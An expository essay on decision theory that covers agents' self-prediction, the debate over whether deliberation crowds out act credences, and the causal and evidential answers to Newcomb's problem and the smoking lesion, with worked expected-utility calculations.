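# How an agent reasons about its own choices: self-prediction and counterfactual policies in decision theory

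## What a self-model is and why a chooser needs one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose given what it believes and wants. Most of the beliefs that matter to a choice are about the world outside the agent, such as whether it will rain or what a rival will bid, but some are about the agent's own choices. A woman weighing two job offers may already suspect which one she will take, and she also has to work out how her life would go if she took the other. Such beliefs make up a self-model, which consists of a forecast of what the agent will do and a view of what would follow if it did otherwise. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about both parts, and some deny that an agent can forecast a choice it is still making.

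### Options, states and expected utility

An option is something an agent can choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats options and preferences as the field's two central concepts. An agent prefers one option to another when it takes the first to be more desirable or more worth choosing. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome and adds the products.

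The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She gives a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without study and −2 to failing without it. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The sums are:

- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

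So she should study. She could have talked herself out of it by overlooking that studying makes passing more likely. If she is going to pass, she does better without studying (5 against 1), and if she is going to fail, she also does better without it (−2 against −8). On this reasoning, not studying dominates studying, which means that it does better in every state. Because studying changes the chance of passing, the credences in the sum must vary with the option. Decision theorists agree on this, but they disagree about how the credences should vary.

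An option also needs the right description. Suppose a walker finds a blueberry that, for all she knows, might be poisonous. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) points out that "eat a blueberry" cannot be her option, because that description leaves the risk of poison out of her calculation. Her option is to eat the berry, whatever it is. Theorists also disagree about whether options are bodily acts such as raising an arm, inner events of deciding or trying, or whole policies. The philosophers Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich, James Joyce and Brian Hedden have made proposals of the second kind.

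### Policies

A policy is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. For example, a shop clerk can see whether the manager is watching, and can either be honest or steal from the till. Two possible observations and two possible acts make four policies.

| Policy | Manager watching | Manager absent |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | Honest | Honest |
| Honest only when watched | Honest | Steal |
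| Honest only when alone | Steal | Honest |
| Always steal | Steal | Steal |

An agent with *n* acts and *m* possible observations has *n* to the power *m* policies. This number grows quickly, reaching 59,049 with three acts and ten observations.

A policy includes choices for situations the agent may never face. If the manager never leaves the shop, the clerk acts only on the first column of the table, and a clerk who is always honest behaves exactly like one who is honest only when watched. The two would still act differently if unwatched. That difference can matter to an employer deciding whether to leave the clerk alone, and to the clerk too, if the employer can guess the clerk's policy.

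### The forecast and the counterfactual

Not every chooser needs a self-model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two imaginary characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from his inputs to its outputs and look for the best input without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her decision is part of that world, so a full picture of the world would include it. Other parts of the world may also depend on facts about her, since it may contain copies of her or people who have predicted what she will do. Real agents are in Emmy's position, although for many everyday choices they can safely reason as Alexei does.

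The forecast is the agent's prediction of what it will do. In its simplest form, it is a set of act credences, which are the agent's degrees of confidence that it will take each option. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses such credences to model deliberation as a process over time. His agent starts out unsure what it will choose, compares its options, becomes more confident that it will choose the one that looks better, and then compares them again using its updated credences.

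The second part of the self-model consists of counterfactuals about what would follow if the agent chose otherwise. A counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if some condition held, whether or not it actually does. Comparing options seems to require such claims, since the agent will take only one of the options it compares. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who held that one cannot discuss decision making at all without them. Bonanno himself thinks that a simpler kind of "if" will do, provided the agent regards every option as one it might take. Skyrms, in *Bayesian subjunctive conditionals for games and decisions*, observes that decision theory has always relied on counterfactuals, and that theorists handle them so smoothly that they rarely discuss them except where they cause trouble.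 The trouble is easiest to see with a computer program. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* points out that a decision procedure will select exactly one action, and that it is not obvious what it means to ask what "would happen" if it selected another.

An agent's self-model can predict its choices correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if it chose differently. A driver might be certain that she will take the motorway to work, and be right every morning. But if she believes the back road would take an hour, when it would take twenty minutes, she makes the wrong choice every day and never finds out. Demski and Garrabrant warn that artificial agents can fall into this pattern. A false counterfactual can make an option look bad, so the agent avoids it and never gets the experience that would have corrected the mistake.

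English marks a related difference in the verb. Krzyżanowska (2020), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, tells of a man named Charlie who is short of money. A friend who does not know this sees him in a Maserati showroom and concludes that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he can afford a five-star hotel. As a piece of inference this is sound enough, because people who buy such cars are usually rich. It would be terrible advice. Put into Charlie's own mouth, the two readings come out as a pair:

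- "If I buy a Maserati, I can afford a five-star hotel."
- "If I were to buy a Maserati, I could afford a five-star hotel."

The first can be read as a remark about what the purchase would reveal. The second is most naturally read as a claim about how the purchase would affect Charlie's finances, and that claim is false, because he would have to take out an enormous loan.

The grammar is only a rough guide. Many plain "if I do" sentences give good advice ("If we take a cab, we won't be late"), and the philosopher Keith DeRose holds that speakers use the "were to" form mainly to hint that they may not do the thing. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, trace the difference to two ways of supposing. Suppose that Richard Nixon did in fact press the nuclear button one night in the 1970s. Since no nuclear war followed, some safeguard must have stopped the launch.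 Now suppose instead that he had pressed it. Then the missiles fly, and the Russians retaliate. Both cases suppose that Nixon pressed the button, but in the first the reasoner treats this as news and fits it to everything else they know, while in the second they imagine the world changed at that point and work out what would follow.

### Newcomb's problem

For most choices, the two ways of supposing lead to the same decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that the physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they do not, and that the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into decision theory in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box that holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only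 that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an option by how good it expects the outcome to be, given that it chooses that option. The choice counts as evidence about the prediction. Given that the agent takes one box, its credence that the million is there is 0.99, and given that it takes both, its credence is 0.01:

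- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Taking one box has a much higher expected payoff. With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one box to come out ahead.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an option by what choosing it would bring about. Taking a box cannot change what the predictor has already put there, so the same credence belongs in both sums. Call it *q*, the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box:

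- One box: *q* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 1,000,000*q*
- Both boxes: *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Both boxes win by exactly 1,000 dollars, whatever *q* is.

The value of *q* depends on the agent's forecast of its own choice. If the agent's act credence for taking one box is *c*, then *q* = 0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*), and the causal values are as follows.

| Act credence for one box (*c*) | Credence in the million (*q*) | One box | Both boxes |
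|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

A causal theorist compares the two values within a row and always finds that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more. An evidential theorist compares the 990,000 dollars in the top row with the 11,000 in the bottom one. The two can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether an agent that imagines choosing differently should also imagine having a different forecast of itself and a different credence about the box.

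Each side can accuse the other of the exam student's kind of mistake. To the evidential theorist, "taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did" sounds like "idleness is better whatever the result". The causal theorist replies that studying helps to produce a pass, while taking one box does nothing to produce a million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causal side with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without hearing it. The obvious reply is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, but flying business class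 doesn't make anyone rich. In their view, the one-boxers were lucky to face a full box. The textbook reports no consensus after more than fifty years of argument.

It also sets a harder test for the evidential view. Before the choice, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000 dollars. An evidential agent that saw the contents would take both boxes, because its choice would no longer be evidence about them. The agent can foresee this, so refusing to pay is evidence that it will take both boxes and that the predictor left the opaque one empty. That makes refusing worth about 11,000 dollars, while paying and then taking one box is worth 890,000. The agent therefore pays to avoid free information, because it predicts how it would choose after receiving it.

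The predictor in the story doesn't have to be magical. Schwarz notes that AI researchers take for granted that they can predict an artificial agent's actions from its internal architecture and inputs, yet they still use decision theory to describe how it chooses. A milder version of the story arises when two people who think alike must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each person's choice is evidence of what the other will do but has no effect on it.

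Causal theorists can also concede part of the case for one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that before the predictor makes its forecast, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will then put the million in, but that once the forecast has been made, taking one box is irrational. An agent who accepts this judges the disposition rational and the act it leads to irrational. Some theorists conclude from this that the agent should have been evaluating its policy from the start.

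Accounts of how an agent should reason about its own choices differ on three questions. The first is whether the agent may predict its choice while still making it. Bonanno cites Isaac Levi, Wolfgang Spohn and Itzhak Gilboa, who rule out beliefs about a present choice but allow them about later ones, whereas Huttegger's agent has beliefs about its present choice throughout deliberation. The second is what the agent holds fixed when it imagines choosing differently. It should take both boxes if it holds fixed the contents of the opaque box, but only one if it holds fixed the predictor's accuracy. The third is what the agent can say about situations it never meets, such as an empty shop for a clerk whose manager never goes home, or a position in a game that the players never reach if they all follow their plans.

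## The view that a deliberating agent has no beliefs about its present choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent who is still making a choice should assign no probability to what she will choose. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction." For example, a waiter who knows a diner's habits may be 70% confident that she will order red wine rather than white, but the diner herself should have no such probability while she is deciding. The view applies only to her present choice, so she may still assign a probability to what she will drink next Tuesday.

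Spohn defended the view in a 1977 passage that Hájek quotes and attacks in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Spohn argues that act credences play no part in choosing. The diner needs to know what each order would lead to and how much she would like it, but not how likely she is to place it. Likewise, the student deciding whether to study for her exam never used her confidence that she would study in her calculations. Spohn adds that because an act credence would not affect a person's preferences or actions, nobody could infer it from them. He concludes that a model of her decision should leave it out.

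### Bets on one's own act

Spohn also argues from betting, relying on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 account of credence. Ramsey took a person's degree of belief to be the extent to which she is prepared to act on the belief, and he measured it with bets. He thought that people bet all the time, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. The value of a bet to a person is its expected utility, so if she will give up at most 0.7 units of utility for a bet that yields 1 unit if it rains and nothing otherwise, her credence in rain is 0.7.

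*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains why this method fails for an act that the person is still choosing. Suppose the diner values red wine at 10 and white wine at 7, and a friend offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if she orders the red.

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Orders red | 10 + 5 − 1 = 14 | 10 |
| Orders white | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 |

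She takes the bet and orders the red. Her credence that she will order the red is not in the table, because the bet only adds a net prize of 4 to that order. Her friend learns that she likes red wine and prizes, but not how confident she was that she would order it.

Bets on the white wine illustrate Spohn's point that only the gain matters, whatever the odds. The diner will switch to white if a bet on it brings her a net gain of more than 3. She will therefore pay 46 for a bet that returns 50 if she orders white, because that makes the white worth 11. She will refuse to pay 0.1 for a bet that returns 2, because that makes the white worth only 8.9. If bets measured her credence that she will order white, accepting the first bet would imply a credence of at least 0.92, and refusing the second would imply one of at most 0.05.

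Ramsey seems to have held this view. In 1929 he wrote that a person deliberating about an act is not trying to discover whether she will do it, since it is "within our power to make true or false". He thought she could have a credence about what will happen if she does it without having one about whether she will. He made an exception for future conduct. Someone who has taken up a hard task can ask whether she will keep it up, but only by treating her future self as if it were another person.

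### Levi's argument

Rabinowicz challenged both Spohn and Levi in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (2002). Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He argues that if an agent's bets on its own choices did measure a credence, the agent would have no choice left to make. This goes beyond the claim that such bets measure nothing. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b*, and someone offers it a bet that costs *P* and pays *S* if the agent does *a*.

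1. The agent can do *a* or *b*, with or without the bet, so it now has four options.
2. Doing *a* with the bet is worth *S* − *P* more than doing *a* without it. As long as *P* is less than *S*, it is the best of the four.
3. The agent will therefore pay any price up to *S*. Its betting rate, which is the highest price it will pay divided by the prize, is 1.
4. If its betting rate is its credence, the agent is certain that it will do *a*.
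5. An agent that is certain it will do *a* has ruled out *b*, so *b* is no longer one of its options.
6. Only the best option remains. Principles of choice are supposed to narrow an agent's options down to the acceptable ones, and here they have nothing to narrow.

The same thing happens with more options. If *a* and *b* tie for best and *c* is worse, the agent will pay up to the full prize for a bet that it will do either *a* or *b*, and *c* no longer counts as an option. Levi thinks it obvious that principles of choice must sometimes rule out an option, so he rejects the act credences that led to this result.

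The fifth step depends on what Levi calls the weak thesis, that an agent choosing among several options must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it is certain of excludes that option. His strong thesis is that the agent should have no credence in any claim about which option it will take, except the trivial claim that it will take one of them. Rabinowicz had put the weak thesis differently, as a ban on act credences of 0 and 1. Levi finds that too strict, because a credence of 0 does not always rule a thing out. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it remains possible that it never does. The betting argument needs certainty that rules out the alternatives, and Levi thinks he can have it because the fair price is exactly *S*, not *S* less some tiny amount.

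Levi's conclusion depends on two assumptions, that credences are betting rates and that principles of choice should sometimes have something to rule out. He grants that a person could give up either one without contradiction, and he denies that an agent with act credences contradicts itself, though readers sometimes take him to be saying so. An agent could have act credences while it deliberates, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that does nothing, because the agent could not use them to work out the value of its options.

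The thesis has consequences for Newcomb's problem even in this modest form. Levi takes the predictor's reliability to be the probability that a person does what the predictor has forecast. Suppose that 99% of forecasts of each kind come true. The evidential theorist needs the reverse probability, that the predictor forecast one box given that the agent takes one box, and this depends on how common such forecasts are. If the agent thinks a one-box forecast is as likely as not, this probability is 0.99. If the agent gives a one-box forecast only a 1% chance, it falls to 0.5. But a credence about the forecast, together with the 99% reliability, fixes a credence about the act (50% that the agent takes one box in the first case and about 2% in the second). Levi concludes that a problem stated in this way is not a proper decision problem. The difficulty disappears if the problem is instead stated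 using the predictor's accuracy among people who take one box and among people who take both. The evidential theorist can then calculate expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both without a credence about the act, and Levi accepts theories that use only credences about results given each option.

### Credences that do not show up as bets

Most critics attack the fourth step, where Levi moves from betting rate to credence. Rabinowicz argued that when the offer of a bet itself changes how likely an event is, betting rates no longer reveal the credence, which may still exist. Hájek gives the example of a man who is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he were offered a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake for hours. His reluctance to bet would not show that he had no credence before the offer. Joyce likewise says that the trouble with bets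 shows only that credences about acts are hard to measure.

Rabinowicz also objected that an agent might be willing to take the bet together with doing *a*, but unwilling to take the bet on its own. If it has any doubt about whether it will do *a*, it will be wary of paying as much for the bet as it could win back. Levi answers that this conflates two situations. If the diner controls what she orders, she can choose "red wine with the bet" as an option, and there is nothing to doubt. If she does not control it, she may well have a credence about the order, as a spectator would, but then she isn't deliberating about it.

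This reply deals with the wary bettor, but it does not show that credence and betting rate are the same. Levi says he always meant his argument to be conditional on their being the same, so a critic can reject that assumption and still accept the rest of the argument.

Hájek also objects to the later steps. A rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, since it may have evidence of its past lapses. Even if it were certain, it might need time to work out which option is rational, and until then it could not rule out the others. In Levi's text the agent's certainty comes from the bet, so the first objection adds little for anyone who accepts the bet as a measure. The second is more damaging, because Levi begins with an agent that already prefers *a* to *b*, and much of deliberation is finding out which option one prefers. Hájek also distinguishes being sure that one won't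 do something from being unable to do it. A diner who is certain that she will drink the red can still order the white, and she can still check that the red is the better choice.

### Whether act credences have a use

If the betting argument depends on an assumption that critics can reject, Spohn's complaint that act credences serve no purpose matters more. Joyce accepts much of this complaint in his 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price quote at length. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that act credences neither justify an act nor affect its value. But he thinks they help explain how a decision comes about. On his account, a person who sees an act as under her control must believe that if she decides to do it, she will. While she deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on the act rises as the act looks better and falls as it looks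 worse, and she has decided once she is certain.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they like about the acts they are considering, because beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. A diner who has ordered red wine on nine evenings out of ten need not be 90% confident that she will order it tonight. If her growing confidence that she will decide on white helps to bring that decision about, the confidence is itself evidence for the decision. Joyce therefore does not count it as wishful thinking, even though she has learned nothing new about her habits. The freedom covers only acts that she is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend entirely on her decision.

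Spohn and Levi can answer part of this. The belief "if I decide on white, I will order white" is a credence about an act given a decision, and Ramsey pointed out that one can have such a credence without having any credence about the "if" clause. So believing that one is in control does not require an act credence. Joyce has to rely on his account of how deciding works, which treats deliberation as growing confidence.

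Hájek finds more uses for act credences, an agent's credences about what it will choose. In causal decision theory, an agent's credence about the state of the world can depend on its act credences. In Newcomb's problem, for example, its credence that the opaque box contains a million dollars depends on how likely it thinks it is to take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whatever that credence is, but in problems where the recommendation varies with it, an agent without act credences could not complete the calculation. Game theorists also assign players probabilities for their own moves in several standard definitions of equilibrium, and other theorists use act credences to find choices that stay stable under reflection. These examples refute the claim that act credences can have no role in any theory of choice. They are less persuasive to someone who rejects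 those theories for other reasons, and Levi regards the conflict between evidential and causal decision theory as itself a product of the mistake of assigning act credences.

Hájek then argues that doing without these credences causes problems. A person who lacks a credence about his choice must also lack credences about other matters. Suppose he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that his wife will worry either. He may also be 50% confident that he will go before he starts to deliberate, have no credence while he deliberates, and have a new one when he finishes, although the usual rules allow credences to change only in response to evidence. Finally, it seems clear to Hájek that he can compare how likely his options are while deliberating.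 At a very odd restaurant, he is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common and harmless. (The title plays on DARC, Hájek's abbreviation for the thesis that "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) For example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, which she is now thinking over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet reached another figure. Her credence that the butler will strike again is also suspended, like the husband's credence about his wife. An airport arrivals board has a similar gap while its flaps are turning.

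The comparison makes the gaps look much less alarming, but it doesn't show that deliberation must produce them. Liu and Price admit that one could equally say Marple keeps her 75% and marks it as out of date. They also imagine two creatures that decide whether to go left or right by tossing something. One tosses a coin inside itself and can estimate the result during the toss. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and can't estimate anything until the processor is back. If people resemble the second creature, they lack act credences while choosing, but only because of how they are built, though Liu and Price think there is also a deeper reason.

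### Transparency

A person searches her memory to say whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, but she looks out of the window to say whether she believes it is raining now. She answers the second question, which is about her own mind, by answering one about the weather. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to what the belief is about. Richard Moran, whose account Liu and Price adopt, extends it to action. A person who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what there is most reason to do, and she comes to know what she will do by deciding.

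Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks the guest whether he wants toast today, which calls for a decision, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow, which calls for a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner instead asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. While the guest is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

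On this account, Levi and Joyce agree about more than they realise. Both accept that a person does not decide what to do by consulting her past behaviour. Levi and Ramsey use the word "belief" only for states governed by evidence, so for them an intention to order red is not a belief about what one will order. Joyce thinks the intention does involve a belief, but he exempts that belief from the usual rules of evidence. Transparency also explains why "I am likely to do it, so I should" is a poor argument. The diner's knowledge of what she will order is supposed to come from her reasons for ordering it, so it cannot be one of those reasons. She might order the red to prove an earlier forecast right, but then her reason is that she made the forecast.

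Suppose a guest is deciding whether to have toast, and a phone in his pocket that tracks his habits puts the chance that he will at 80%. The guest and phone together have a credence about the present choice. Liu and Price reply that the phone is not part of the agent, because it shares no responsibility for what he decides. They concede that if "agent" is used more loosely, a deliberating agent can have a credence about its present choice.

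That makes their reconciliation of the two sides persuasive as an account of Levi and Joyce, but it leaves a substantive question open. The guest can read the phone's forecast and believe it, and he then has a well-founded belief about what he is about to do before he has decided. Either he must lose that belief in order to decide, or he can keep it while he deliberates.

### Certain and still undecided

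In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft dated April 2026, Hieronymi argues that a deliberating agent can keep a prediction of his own choice. She starts by contrasting predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You expect to lose in both cases, but the prediction rests on evidence, such as your opponent's skill, while the decision rests on whatever you think makes losing worthwhile. Hieronymi agrees with Levi that no amount of predicting adds up to a decision, but she denies that the two need to be kept apart.

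Much of the writing on this subject concerns people who foresee that they will later act badly, such as Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't because he is a procrastinator. Hieronymi considers people who foresee that they will do what they want themselves to do. One example is a woman who is thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend enough to be sure of it too. But the decision is momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to, so she is certain of what she will decide but has not yet decided. Hieronymi points out that the woman's trust in her friend can only grow as she moves towards adopting, and that it would be odd to insist that she must forget the prediction before she can decide.

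The friend's word matters to the example because, if the woman had reached her forecast by going over the reasons for adopting, a critic could say that she had already decided while predicting. Hieronymi accepts that this may often happen. In her other, more fanciful example, a man pays neuroscientists to ensure, with a chip in his brain, that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch with his coffee, but remains confident that he will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks "eh, fine", and goes.

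Her diagnosis is that people confuse what is certain with what is impervious, meaning beyond the reach of one's decisions. It makes no sense to decide whether one will ever die. Nor does it make sense to decide whether a genetic condition will become fatal if it has a 30% chance of doing so whatever one does, even though that outcome is uncertain. The woman is certain of the adoption, but it depends on her decision, so she would be making a mistake if she sat back and waited for it to happen.

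Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, makes a similar distinction using two people who hope to run a marathon. One has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The other trains reliably but needs a place in the race, which a lottery gives to 30% of applicants. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to think of her chances as the second does, because whether she gives up training is up to her. Vavova doesn't conclude that the first runner has no credence about whether she will give up. The 30% figure is evidence that training will be hard and a reason to arrange some support, and in Vavova's view it matters to her differently than it would to a spectator.

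If Hieronymi is right, Levi's weak thesis is false as a general rule. An agent can be certain that it will do *a* and still have *b* as an option, since it would do *b* if it decided differently. The fifth step of his argument then fails even for someone who accepts the bet as a measure of credence. Defenders could reply that the woman's certainty must lapse briefly when she actually decides, but they would need a reason that doesn't already assume the thesis. Hieronymi's case is less of a threat to Spohn's narrower point, because the woman's confidence that she will adopt the child doesn't settle whether she should, and Hieronymi never uses it to settle that.

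Hieronymi accepts that every decision has an alternative, because the question "whether to adopt" can be answered yes or no, but she denies that the woman has to dwell on the future in which she says no. Someone who works out whether two times two is four rejects the negative answer without imagining a world in which it is true. This account fits a decision that depends on the reasons in favour of one course. It fits less well with expected utility, which requires the agent to assign a value to every option before identifying the best, including any option it is certain it will not take.

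## What changes when the act changes: causal and evidential answers

To value an option, an agent has to imagine choosing it and work out what else would be different. Under causal decision theory, a smoker who imagines refusing a cigarette keeps all her other beliefs about herself as they are. Under evidential decision theory, she imagines the kind of person who refuses cigarettes, who may differ from her in other ways.

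### The formulas

On both theories the value of an option is its expected utility, but the credences in the sum differ. Let *A* be an act, *S* a state of the world and *u*(*A*, *S*) the utility of doing *A* in *S*, and let Σ stand for a sum over all the states. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the evidential value of an act as

*V*(*A*) = Σ Cr(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Here Cr(*S* | *A*) is the agent's conditional credence in *S* given *A*, which is its credence in both together divided by its credence in *A*. (The division is undefined if the credence in *A* is zero.) On the usual rule for learning, Cr(*S* | *A*) is also the credence the agent should have in *S* after learning only that *A* is true. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, therefore describes evidential agents as valuing an act as if they had learned that they did it.

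Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, have the agent ask, for each act, what would happen if it performed that act. Their formula replaces the conditional credence with a credence in a counterfactual:

*U*(*A*) = Σ Cr(*A* □→ *S*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

The box and arrow stand for "if *A* were done, *S* would be the case". The two credences can move in opposite directions. In Fusco's example, a woman who doesn't know how rich she is learns that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex, which is good evidence that she is rich. But if she bought a Rolex, she would be poorer than if she bought a Timex.

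The philosopher David Lewis gave a third formula. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Writing *K* for such a hypothesis, and now summing over hypotheses, the value of an act is

*U*(*A*) = Σ Cr(*K*) × *u*(*A*, *K*)

No act appears inside the credence, so the agent uses the same credences for every option. Lewis thought this essential, in a passage that Neal (2026) quotes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The student deciding whether to study for her exam shows why the formula doesn't excuse idleness. Suppose she is 20% confident that she would pass either way, 70% confident that she would pass only if she studied, and 10% confident that she would fail either way. With the same utilities as before, the sums are:

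- Study: 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6

These are the values she had already reached. The 70% hypothesis now includes the effect of studying, so she can account for that effect while holding all three credences fixed.

Most writers treat the last two formulas as versions of one theory. Brian Hedden disagrees in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), because an act can cause a good outcome that would have happened anyway. If two neighbours both call an ambulance and either call would have been enough, each call arguably helps to cause the rescue, even though the rescue would have happened without it. Hedden thinks an agent should go by what would happen if it chose each act, so he prefers the counterfactual version. The difference rarely matters in the cases that divide causal from evidential theorists.

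### The smoking lesion

In the standard medical example, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Susan puts the chance that she has the lesion at 0.8 given that she smokes, and at 0.2 given that she doesn't. She assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −100 to cancer.

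| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −100 | 0 |

The evidential values are:

- Smoke: 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79
- Don't smoke: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

On the causal calculation, Susan uses one credence *q* that she has the lesion:

- Smoke: *q* × (−99) + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 − 100*q*
- Don't smoke: *q* × (−100) + (1 − *q*) × 0 = −100*q*

Smoking is better by 1 whatever *q* is. If Susan thinks she is as likely to smoke as not, *q* is 0.5, and the values are −49 for smoking and −50 for not smoking. If she is 90% sure that she will smoke, *q* is 0.74, and both values fall by 24, to −73 and −74.

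This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, but opinion is far less divided. As far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that Susan should smoke. Many evidential theorists reach this answer by arguing that she can feel her craving for cigarettes, and so would learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

Susan treats her character differently in the two calculations. In the evidential one, her opinion of it changes with the option she considers, so when she imagines abstaining, she imagines being someone who probably never had the lesion. In the causal one, she keeps her present opinion of it under both options. If she is 74% confident that she has the lesion, she imagines smoking with a 74% chance of having it, and then abstaining with the same 74% chance. One of these options may be something that a person like her would hardly ever do, so she may have to imagine acting out of character.

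Lewis thought that the two sides relied on different kinds of "if". *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) quotes a passage in which he wrote that one-boxers are convinced by the thought "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be poorer by a thousand. The two sentences about Charlie and the Maserati differ in the same way. Lewis considered the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

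### Acts as interventions

Statisticians have a way to make "the same woman, acting differently" precise. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the smoking lesion as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes a variable from its causes and from a term that covers everything the model leaves out:

- lesion = *f*(other causes)
- smoking = *f*(lesion, other causes)
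- cancer = *f*(lesion, smoking, other causes)
- utility = *f*(smoking, cancer, other causes)

(The *f* in each line is a different function.) To find out what would happen if Susan smoked, the modeller deletes the second equation and replaces the smoking variable with "smokes" in the others. The lesion keeps its value because its equation comes before the deleted one. This resembles an experiment that randomly assigns people to smoke or not, in which smokers and non-smokers would have the lesion equally often.

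The philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that an agent should regard its own choice as an intervention of this kind, coming from outside the causal model. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, writes their rule as the evidential formula with one alteration, in which the agent conditions on *deciding* to do *A*:

*V*(decide *A*) = Σ Cr(*S* | decide *A*) × *u*(decide *A*, *S*)

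The argument relies on the causal Markov condition, according to which two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the reasoner already has information about something they both affect. As an intervention, Susan's decision to smoke has no causes within the model, so it shares no cause with her cancer and gives her no evidence about the lesion. The evidential formula then recommends smoking, as well as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Meek and Glymour are right, causal and evidential theorists can agree on the formula and differ only over what counts as a choice.

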